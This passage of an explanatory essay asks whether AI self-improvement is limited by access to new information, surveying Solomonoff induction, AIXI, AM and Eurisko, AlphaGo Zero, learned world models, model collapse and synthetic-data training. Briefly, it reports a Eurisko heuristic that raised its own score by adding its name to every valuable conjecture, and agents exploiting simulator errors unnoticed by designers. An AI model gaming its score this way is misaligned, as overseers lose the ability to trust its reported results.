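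Solomonoff treated a scientist's whole career, including the hypotheses, experimental set-ups and outcomes, as one long string of bits. When the learner also acts, the bound covers only the string it actually experiences. An agent that only ever looks at a blank wall will soon predict the wall perfectly, and so satisfy the bound, without learning what it would have seen elsewhere.

Hutter extended the method to agents in 2000 with a design called AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be its environment, weights them by length and by fit with its experience, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Its choices therefore depend partly on the initial weights, which depend on the programming language used to measure length. A bad choice of language only adds a constant to the bound for a predictor, but an agent may never recover from it. Jan Leike and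 Hutter showed in 2015 that some choices make AIXI assign such a high probability to disaster after unfamiliar actions that it never tries them, and so never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

### An agent inside its environment

No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI, because both consider infinitely many programs. Both also treat the learner as separate from its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it learns about. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) credits Javed and Sutton with the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is bigger than the agent. The agent may not have room for the best fixed solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one.

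Lewandowski and colleagues make this precise using environments like Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an infinite two-dimensional grid. The grid can carry out any computation, so a patch of it can work as an agent, with some cells as memory and others for input and output. The patch's finite size limits what it can do. An agent with ten cells of memory has only 1,024 possible states, so if its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. A larger agent can go longer without repeating itself, but every agent has some limit, unlike the grid around it.

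Lewandowski and colleagues define a measure of continual adaptation called interactivity, which is the complexity of an agent's future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known. An agent scores close to zero if it always does the same thing, because its future behaviour is simple, or if it acts on coin flips, because its past doesn't help predict what it will do next. To score highly, it must behave in complicated ways that can be predicted from its experience. They prove that the highest possible score depends on the agent's capacity, and that an agent trying to maximise a practical version of the score does worse if it stops learning.

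Much of this result follows from the definitions, so it doesn't prove that an agent always has something useful to learn. The environment is assumed to be infinite. The practical score is the prediction error of a frozen predictor minus the error of one that keeps learning, so any agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. An agent with a different goal, such as winning at noughts and crosses, loses nothing by stopping once it plays perfectly.

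In the paper's experiment, the agents observed only their own actions. Agents with deep linear networks, a simple kind of network, maintained their scores by producing shifting waves of actions that their predictors had to keep relearning. Agents with nonlinear networks, which are more common, failed to maintain their scores. The successful agents could keep learning without any contact with an outside world, but they learned only to predict their own actions, so endless learning does not guarantee endless improvement at anything else.

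The big world hypothesis accounts for limited memory, which Solomonoff's bound leaves out. Like any learner with limited computing power, an agent inside the grid can still learn from results after it knows the rules, but it has to store what it learns. If it must keep its old skills while acquiring new ones, it may run out of memory before it runs out of things to learn.

### Benthall's recalcitrance of data

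Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that self-modification alone won't produce an intelligence explosion, because a system also needs data from outside. He starts from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is a system's intelligence, O is the effort put into increasing it, and R is its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. If the system works on itself, O rises with I. If R is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Benthall points out that R might rise too. If it rises in proportion to I, it cancels out the growth in O, and intelligence increases by about the same amount each year.

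He then looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence, and lists four ways to improve it. A system can calculate more accurately, up to perfect accuracy, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could change its prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any data, but without data it has no good reason to prefer one prior to another. Finally, it can get better data, and Benthall finds no bound on improvement from this. He describes the recalcitrance of improving data as unknown because the system has to interact with its environment to collect it and, depending on the environment, each new piece may be harder to get than the one before.

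Benthall's subtitle describes the paper as refuting Bostrom's argument, but he says in the text that his argument is not decisive. It also gives little support to the claim that improvement stops near human level, because rising recalcitrance slows improvement without stopping it. Even if effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance in proportion to its square, intelligence grows as the square root of time, which has no upper bound. Benthall's limits on accuracy and speed don't stop a system at human level either, because perfect calculation is far beyond any person.

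The rope example shows why it is hard to know in general whether data get harder to collect as intelligence rises. The engineer needs one more test each time she halves the range, while her colleague needs twice as many new records as for the previous halving. A learner that becomes clever enough to design its own tests moves from the colleague's position to the engineer's, so its data become easier to collect. But it may also be using up the easy discoveries, leaving the harder ones. Only measurements in particular fields can show which effect is larger, because Bostrom's formula doesn't determine it.

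### Limits on prediction

Some information is out of reach in practice, however clever the learner. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, considers an argument from Anderson and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that the environment's complexity limits prediction, and therefore intelligence. Lawrence observes that uncertainty grows the further ahead one predicts, until more computing power no longer helps.

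Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every day. To forecast one day further ahead with the same accuracy, the forecaster has to halve the error in today's measurements. To forecast ten days further ahead, she has to measure about a thousand times more precisely, and at some point nobody can afford instruments that precise.

This limit applies to both people and machines, so it would stop machines near human level only if people were already close to it. Sotala sees little reason to think they are. He cites a forecasting tournament, run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, in which volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events. The best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the rest predicted events 100 days away, so ordinary forecasters are well short of the limit. The tournament provides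 less evidence about the superforecasters, who might be close to it. But weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork and intuition before modern meteorology, so a field that looks unpredictable may only lack the right theory and instruments.

An agent that can act also has less need for long forecasts. A cyclist can't predict the gusts ahead, but she stays upright by correcting her balance after each one. Sotala makes a similar point about games, where an expert can't work out a winning plan from the first move but adapts better than a novice as the game develops.

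### How much can a better reasoner get from the same data?

A system that can't get more data might still make better use of what it has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, takes this idea to an extreme in the short story "That Alien Message". The stars begin to flicker in a code of one bit a second, and a human race with an average IQ of 140 spends decades studying the resulting pictures. People work out the physics of the senders' universe and eventually outwit the aliens who live there. The humans in the story stand for a superintelligent AI, and the slow, rather dim aliens for us.

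Yudkowsky accepts that a limit exists, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, but he thinks people are nowhere near it. If one reasoner rules out half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation and another rules out a quarter, the first needs 30 observations to narrow a billion hypotheses down to one, and the second needs 73. If all the hypotheses were equally likely at the start, even a cleverer reasoner couldn't expect to need many fewer than 30 yes-or-no observations.

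In his most famous and much bolder example, he claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The number of bits available doesn't rule this out. One uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at three bytes a pixel, contains more than seven million bits, far more than it takes to write down Einstein's equations. But those bits can help identify the law of gravity only if they would be different under a different law.

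*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, an essay by a computational physicist, argues that it couldn't. A film of two falling apples shows them accelerating downwards side by side. They don't visibly move towards each other, because their gravitational attraction is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. The ground could be exerting a constant force on everything, or the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, and neither explanation requires an enormous planet out of view. The essay's own pictures of an apple and some grass were made by computer graphics programs that contain neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

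In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects by isolating it from everything else, as the biologist did with the weed. He used a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. People needed telescopes to distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's, since Mercury's orbit turns by only about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the sun bends starlight by an even smaller angle.

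Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would be considering general relativity, perhaps behind Newton's theory. A commenter on the essay added that Einstein's equations might seem about as simple as Newton's to a mind thoroughly familiar with curved geometry. This could be true, but a reasoner that considers every simple theory has general relativity on its list before it sees any apples. The film would do little to move the theory up the list, and the reasoner couldn't rely on it without better evidence.

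Today's learners also fall well short of the ideal. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, to predict the positions of planets. It predicted new orbits accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the problem remained even with training sets of 20 billion tokens, the small units into which the data are divided.

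Newton found his law with far fewer observations, so this result fits Yudkowsky's view that a learner can leave most of the value in its data unused. Such a system could improve a good deal through better reasoning alone. The result also shows that good predictions don't guarantee a correct theory, since the transformer could predict positions well without knowing the law. An agent that could change a planet's mass or push it into an unusual orbit could create cases where a mere pattern and the true law give different predictions.

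### What an acting agent needs

An agent that can act therefore escapes the information objection only if its environment contains structure it hasn't yet learned and its actions can reveal that structure. A perfect player has nothing more to learn from noughts and crosses, and a fair roulette wheel has no pattern to find. An agent that can count snails but not plant weed will never discover whether weed brings snails or snails bring weed, and one that can only open boxes will find the ball slowly.

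The agent must also get feedback that it can interpret, and research on human experts shows that some professions don't provide it. Sotala reports a comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon finds out whether it was right, whereas an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never learn the answer. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from opposing schools of thought about expert judgement, agreed that reliable intuition requires stable links between cues and outcomes, and long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

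An AI system doing the analyst's job would have the same difficulty, even though there was plenty in the world for it to learn. It might get some of the missing feedback from old records. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up. A system could practise on old intelligence files in the same way, if someone had recorded what actually happened.

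## Experiments in games and simulated worlds

A computer can simulate the environment a program learns in, using the rules of a game or the axioms of a branch of mathematics, so the program can make millions of attempts without a human teacher. The best-known early programs of this kind, from the 1970s and 1980s, soon stalled, but their successors in the 2010s played far better than the best humans.

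### AM and Eurisko, 1976 to 1983

Douglas Lenat's program AM looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with concepts from elementary set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written. Some heuristics proposed new concepts. Others judged how useful and interesting the results were, according to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and worked on the one with the highest rating.

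*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces how AM reached the prime numbers. Under one heuristic, when some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM made the overlap a new concept. It found that the divisors of some numbers formed a pair, as 1 and 7 do for 7. These numbers are the primes. AM then tried adding pairs of primes and found that the sums covered the even numbers. This was in effect Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have never proved.

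AM's discoveries became rarer as it went on. Lenat first blamed its fixed stock of heuristics, which suited sets better than the new fields AM had reached, and he built Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as concepts. That proved much harder than he expected, and the work led him to a deeper explanation, which he gives in *EURISKO* (1983). AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering or combining these programs. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often gives another sensible definition. But as AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change then mostly produced nonsense. With twenty building blocks, there are 8,000 expressions three blocks long and about ten trillion that are ten blocks long, so useful ones are much harder to find by chance.

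Eurisko's heuristics had the same problem at first, because some contained more than a page of code. Lenat gradually split them into small labelled parts, which reduced the average length of a piece from 60 lines to three, and changes to them began to produce useful heuristics again.

Eurisko gave each concept a score between 0 and 1,000 and revised it with experience. Its best-known success was in a tournament game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and derived design rules from the differences between winners and losers. It cut the score for energy guns from 500 to 100 after finding in these battles that enough armour made a ship immune to them. Most human players entered about twenty large ships with huge guns. Eurisko entered 96 ships, most of them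 slow and heavily armoured with many small missile weapons, and won the American national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

Lenat had not taught the program these designs, but about every twelve hours of running time he removed rules he thought were bad. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. Eurisko did less well in mathematics, where 500 hours of work produced some 200 interesting concepts but no powerful new heuristics specific to the field. One heuristic cheated by adding its own name to the discoverers of every valuable conjecture, which raised its score nearly to the maximum, and Lenat had to make part of the code inaccessible to the heuristics.

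Running out of human mathematics to learn was not what stopped either program. Haase thought that discovery halts when a program can't use its new concepts to make further discoveries. AM got from sets to numbers with a heuristic that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so a list of five things became five identical marks. Lenat recognised these rows of marks as numbers and named them. But the heuristic could only compare lists in a few fixed ways, and a row of identical marks left nothing further to compare, so AM used it successfully only once.

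Sceptics who call unlimited self-improvement a "bootstrap fallacy" usually cite AM and Eurisko. Hall replied that evolution also searches by building on its own results, and by the same reasoning should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he argued, there must be some way to keep such a search productive. Lenat moved in another direction, and his 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum, *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, cited with approval the growing view that a learning program should start with a large body of knowledge rather than try to learn from scratch.

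### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, 2016 and 2017

Thirty years later, a program did learn Go from scratch. Its predecessor, DeepMind's AlphaGo, had started with human games. DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's networks on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move, which it got right 57% of the time. AlphaGo then improved through self-play, in which a system learns by competing against copies of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

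Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. It started with the rules of Go and a network with random settings. For any position, the network gives a probability p to each possible move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, a search uses these outputs to explore 1,600 continuations. It spends more time on moves that look good, and the share of its visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

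(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large settings. The term (z − v)² shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the actual result, and −Σ π log p shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those of the search. The network learns to guess at once what the search took 1,600 continuations to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and finds still better moves for the network to learn.

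AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program with a similar design that had started from human games and won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

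These programs differed in more than their use of human games, so for a closer comparison the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, and at first it also played better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board, and later favored variations that no professional knew.

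People supplied the rules and the program's design, including the knowledge that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected. Each game's result supplied at most one bit, so the results of 4.9 million games came to at most about 600 kilobytes. The search provided much more detailed guidance by giving a full set of move probabilities for every position. Search also remained important after training. The larger network was rated 3,055 when it played without looking ahead and 5,185 with the search, on a scale where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

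None of this information came from outside the computer. The rules of Go determine who wins any sequence of moves, so AlphaGo Zero was using computing power to work out what the rules imply, much as someone can factor a large number without any information beyond the number itself. Its success is therefore strong evidence that a closed system can go far beyond human skill where its starting rules settle every question, but it doesn't show whether such a system can learn facts that the rules leave open.

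The learning curve flattened well above the level of the best human players. In the three-day run, the rating rose by thousands of points on the first day and by only hundreds in the second half. The larger network climbed higher before it also slowed, so the earlier slowdown probably had more to do with network size and training time than with having little left to learn about Go. The same method also worked in other games. AlphaZero, the next program in the series, trained for nine hours at chess, then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. It won 155 and lost six.

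### An imitator that outplayed its teachers, 2024

AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't show how far a program can get by imitation alone. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with about a billion human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained networks to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without giving them a board or the rules. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on players up to 1,300, and another on players up to 1,500. They rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

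The networks that copied players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. For the first network this is a large gain, since a player with a 500-point advantage would normally score about 95% against the weaker player. The network that copied players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them.

The gain depended on how the network chose its moves. When it chose each move about as often as the human players had, it played no better than they did. It improved when the researchers lowered a setting called temperature so that it played the most likely move almost every time.

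A network that imitates several players can outplay them all by always choosing the move it considers most likely. Suppose one player always finds the best of ten possible moves in the opening but plays at random in the endgame, while another does the reverse. If half of all positions come from each phase, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. A network trained equally on both gives the best move a probability of 55% in every position and each of the nine other moves 5%. It is only as good as its teachers if it chooses moves in those proportions, but it plays perfectly if it always chooses the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, when every teacher is equally likely to supply any example, a network that reproduces the teachers' proportions exactly can't beat the best teacher, but one that favours the most common answer sometimes can.

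In the experiment, most of the benefit came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. These were probably positions where weak players might blunder, but in different ways, so the good move was still the most common one.

This method can't remove mistakes that most players share. If 55 out of 100 players fall into the same trap, a network that always plays the most common move will fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why the 1,500 network failed to improve. A player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random slips, but the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 players comes from more than random slips. The stronger players' choices were also less varied in the positions the researchers could compare, so choosing the most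 common move can correct less.

Zhang and colleagues' result shows that an imitator can outperform the best of its teachers by combining what different people know. They say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The result is a problem for the five-step argument only if "human level" means the level of an individual, since the combined knowledge still comes from people.

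### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, so anything it understood about chess strategy came from its own play. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) examines whether some of this knowledge was new to people and whether they could learn it.

Researchers searched the internal activity of AlphaZero's network for patterns that distinguished positions where AlphaZero followed one kind of plan from positions where it followed another. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and it appeared more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Each remaining pattern was a candidate for a concept that strong players might not know.

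Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. Four people are too few to measure the size of the effect, and some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles. Still, grandmasters have absorbed much of what people know about chess, so they should have had little to learn from AlphaZero if it had only reproduced that knowledge.

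### Why games are easy to learn from

In Go and chess, the simulated game is the same as the real one, so a strategy that works in training also works outside it. Each result can be determined correctly and immediately from the rules, and playing more games takes only more computing. AlphaGo Zero finished about nineteen games a second during its three-day run. A baker who tested a new cake every hour, day and night, would need more than 500 years to match the number of games in that run.

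A game also stops providing information once a program has mastered it. The result of a game against an equal opponent gives one bit of information. If the program wins 99 games out of 100, each result gives about 0.08 bits on average, and if it always wins, the results give none. Self-play postpones this because the opponent improves along with the program, but only until both sides play perfectly.

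Mastering Go doesn't teach a program to treat patients or design computer chips, so a self-improving AI would need a long series of other environments. Lenat's conditions for automated discovery already included a way to simulate experiments or carry them out. Reinforcement learning on language models meets this condition in mathematics and programming, which have reliable verifiers, but nobody can write a complete set of rules for most other tasks.

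### Simulators built from recordings

Researchers now try to fill this gap with simulators that a network learns from data. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and lets a person or an AI agent move around in it for a few minutes. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a simulator on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, then trained an agent inside it by reinforcement learning. The agent never practised in the game itself, but in tests there it sometimes mined diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

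Practice let the agent get more from the recordings than imitation did, but this result didn't show that an agent can learn something absent from them. Whether it can depends on what "absent" means. Suppose a taxi firm has records of how long its cars took to drive along each street. No car has gone from the station to the hospital by the canal road, but cars have driven every part of that route on other trips. An agent practising in a simulator built from the records can discover that the canal road is the quickest way, which no driver knew. But if a bridge on that road closed last week, the records don't show it, and the agent will keep recommending the route however long it practises.

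Sceptics who say that a simulated world contains only its builders' assumptions are therefore right about facts such as the closed bridge. But assumptions can have consequences that the builders never worked out, as the rules of Go did. Lenat wrote in 1983 that a program experimenting in a simulator of Newton's mechanics might find Newton's laws, or Lagrange's later reformulation of them, but would not find Einstein's laws.

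An agent can also learn things from a simulator that aren't true outside it. In the spaceship game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This worked in the tournament but would be useless in a real navy. An agent that trains in a learned simulator will exploit the simulator's errors in the same way if they raise its score, and its designers may not notice until it acts in the real world.

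*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (August 2026), a survey from laboratories in China and Singapore, accepts much of the information objection. It says that an agent trained on fixed examples is limited by them and can get new information only through trial and error. It favours simulators because real trials can be expensive, dangerous and hard to run in large numbers, but warns that a simulator that makes wrong predictions with high confidence can be worse than no simulator.

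The survey covers any system that stands in for part of the world and gives an agent feedback, including simulators of physical events, predictors of what a computer command will do, and models that judge whether a plan is safe. Its running example is an agent that shops online. Before clicking "Purchase", the agent can use a simulator to predict the next page and change its plan if the prediction shows an unexpected charge. According to the survey, this help is limited by the agent's existing competence. The agent can also train on thousands of imagined purchases, which can improve its skill, but it also learns any errors in the simulator's feedback. Finally, the agent can make real purchases and use the results to correct both itself and the simulator.

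Of these three uses, only the real purchases add information that the original recordings lacked. A simulator can reduce the number of real trials an agent needs by letting it discard bad plans in simulation, but the agent still needs some contact with the real world wherever the recordings are incomplete or out of date. The survey gives examples of systems that update their simulators with real results, including one that learned on a physical robot. It found little such work on the models that judge whether an agent has succeeded, a judgment that the rules provide in a game.

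## Experiments with language models trained on their own output

No set of rules settles whether a paragraph of ordinary prose is true or useful the way a game's rules settle who won. A language model that trains on its own prose therefore has no check on what it writes unless someone supplies one. Researchers have tried such training with no check, with the model judging its own work, and with tests that compare its answers with something outside the model.

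### Copies of copies

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied training on model output that had not been checked. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on that collection, had it write another, and repeated the process for several generations.

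The researchers tested each generation on real articles and measured its perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 20 equally likely options. When later generations were trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, or about half a bit of extra uncertainty per token. In one example, the prompt was a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued writing about churches but muddled the dates. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

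This is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues trace to three kinds of error. The main one comes from finite samples, as in Zenil and colleagues' formula. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and each generation trains on a thousand texts. There is a 37% chance that none of a generation's texts mentions the disease, and a model that learns only from those texts can't bring it back. A disease that one text in ten mentions is almost certain to survive, so rare material disappears first.

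A second error arises when a model is too simple for its data. If someone summarises the heights of a group of adults and toddlers by a single average and spread, then invents people to match, many of the invented people will have heights that nobody in the group has. A third error comes from the training procedure, which can favour some patterns over others even with unlimited data. All three errors accumulate because each generation is trained on the previous one's output, including its mistakes.

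The models wrote with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so they would have thinned out rare phrases even if they had learned perfectly. The experiment also limited the degradation by starting each new generation from a model that had already trained on the real articles. The damage was partial, since a model with a perplexity of 28 still predicted the articles far better than OPT-125m did before it trained on any of them, when its perplexity was 115.

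Unselected copies of copies would have lost their rare material in the same way even if the original articles had come from authors far more intelligent than any person. Model collapse is therefore good evidence that copying doesn't improve a model, but it gives no reason to expect improvement to stop at human level.

### Keeping the human text

In a second version of the experiment, every generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. The models in this version trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the two versions aren't perfectly comparable, but later research also supports keeping human data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a simple remedy, which is to keep some of the human data and add generated data to it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic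 Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simplified language model that collapse is unavoidable when all the training data are synthetic, and estimates how much synthetic data a mixture can contain before collapse sets in.

Without human data, a chain of models needs more and more samples merely to stay where it is. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat the chain as a random walk, in which each generation takes a step in a random direction and a larger sample makes the step shorter. If each generation trains on n samples and adds an error with variance 1/n, the total after t generations is t/n, which grows without limit. If the samples grow in proportion to the generation number, the total is

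(1/n)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which grows more slowly but still has no limit. If they grow with its square, the total is

(1/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds 1.65/n. Xu and colleagues prove that, when the estimates are unbiased, the samples must indeed grow faster than in proportion. In the last example, the tenth generation needs a hundred times as many samples as the first. All this work would only preserve what the first model knew.

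### Getting more from the same documents

Synthetic data can do more than preserve knowledge if the model does something other than copy. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes two ways to do this and a method for discovering better training procedures. Yang defines a continually self-improving AI as one that, once created, can keep improving itself better than its human creators can improve it.

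The first method, EntiGraph, helps a model learn from a small library. Yang used 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, with 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Without access to the texts, Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Training it directly on the texts lowered its accuracy. Training it on repeated rewordings of the texts, written by a language model, helped a little, but the benefit of adding more soon diminished.

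EntiGraph has a language model list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write about how two or three of them are related. A book with 50 such items provides 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples to write about. Yang turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million this way. After training on them, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of the questions correctly, still without access to the texts. The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages while answering, so training on EntiGraph's output gave about 80% of the improvement that looking up passages did.

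GPT-4 wrote the 455 million tokens, so some of the gain might have come from a stronger model's knowledge. To check this, Yang repeated the experiment with text written by a model about as capable as the one being trained. The scores were lower, but they rose with the amount of text at the same rate as before, and they ended above GPT-4's score without the books. Most of what the trained model learned must therefore have come from the books.

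Yang uses a simplified learner to explain how a model can learn more from text generated from a book than from the book itself. The learner remembers every relation a text states but never combines two of them. If one passage says that Anna is Ben's boss and another says that Ben is Carla's, the learner doesn't know that Anna ranks above Carla until it reads a sentence saying so. EntiGraph writes that sentence. This is a practical case of Turing's point that no real mind sees everything that follows from what it knows. In the mathematical version, the learner's score rises until the new text covers every relation that follows from the books and then levels off, so the books still limit what it can learn.

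The second method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, does not need a stronger model to write the text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Yang's method starts with a pretrained model, finds pairs of related documents in the collection it was pretrained on, and trains the model to write one document in each pair from the other. The model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and a fresh model is trained on the old and new documents together. For instance, the model used a forum post about San Diego coffee houses to write an essay that focused on espresso machines and coffee beans.

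Ordinary pretraining treats each document as independent of the others. To write document d₂ from document d₁, a model has to work out what idea c the two have in common:

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁)

where the sum runs over all the ideas that might lie behind d₁. Yang suggests that the extra skill comes from learning P(c | d₁), the step from a document to the idea behind it. The new documents then pass some of that skill on to the fresh model.

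The smallest test used a model with three billion parameters (adjustable settings), 10 billion tokens of distinct human text, and enough computing power to train on 200 billion tokens. Trained on the same text 20 times, the model averaged 47.7% on six sets of questions about science, general knowledge and common sense. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion tokens of synthetic documents raised the average to 50.0%. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of distinct human text averaged 53.2%. The synthetic documents therefore provided about 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much distinct human text.

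In a larger test, a model with six billion parameters gained 1.3 points from synthetic documents, or 58% of the gain from more human text. That percentage is somewhat inflated because Yang ran short of distinct documents, so the comparison model had only about ten times as much human text instead of twenty. In the smallest test, 15.1% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the real ones. With the larger model, the error rate for synthetic documents fell to 6.5%.

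Training on the synthetic documents helped in these tests even though nobody selected the best ones, so training on unchecked output doesn't inevitably cause collapse. The method added no facts that the original collection lacked, and Yang doesn't claim that it did. It also relied on a separate outside model to pick out the related documents. The cycle ran only once, so the results don't show whether a second round, with the improved model as the writer, would help as much as the first.

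### When a model marks its own work

A model can also write several answers to each question, score them itself, and train on the ones it scored highest. This can work even though no information comes from outside, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes longer than checking them, which requires only one multiplication.

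Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of algebra questions correctly. Another 50% of its answers contain slips, such as a lost minus sign, which it detects when it rereads them. The remaining 20% come from the misconception that the square root of a sum is the sum of the square roots, which the model accepts however often it rereads them. Discarding the answers with slips leaves 30 correct answers out of every 50, so a successor that imitates the remaining answers perfectly will score 60%, twice the original score.

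Further rounds leave the score at 60%, because the successor has no slips left to find and still accepts the misconception as correct. Real models don't get rid of all their slips at once, so their gains would fade over several rounds instead of stopping after one.

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, credit the term to Song and colleagues, who found that a fixed self-improvement loop becomes less effective as a model's ability to solve tasks outpaces its ability to evaluate the results. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* similarly reports that when models revise their own text, the gains usually run out within a few rounds, and a model that reflects badly can become more confident in a false claim.

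Yang tried a much cruder kind of self-checking on s1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" and made it continue. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-question contest for strong school students, rose from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers. The improvement levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and adding the word too many times made the model repeat itself.

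Liu and van der Schaar blame the rigid procedures that people design for such systems. They want an AI agent to assess its own abilities, decide what to learn and how, and change its methods when they stop working. They compare this with an athlete taking up a new sport, who tracks her progress and notices when practising alone has stopped helping and she needs a coach. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows the limit of their proposal, since noticing that she needs a coach doesn't provide the athlete with one. The algebra model might discover its misconception by itself if it tested the rule on 9 + 16, since the square root of 25 is 5, not 7. When it can't check a rule this way, it needs someone or something else to mark its answers.

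### Answers that pass an outside test

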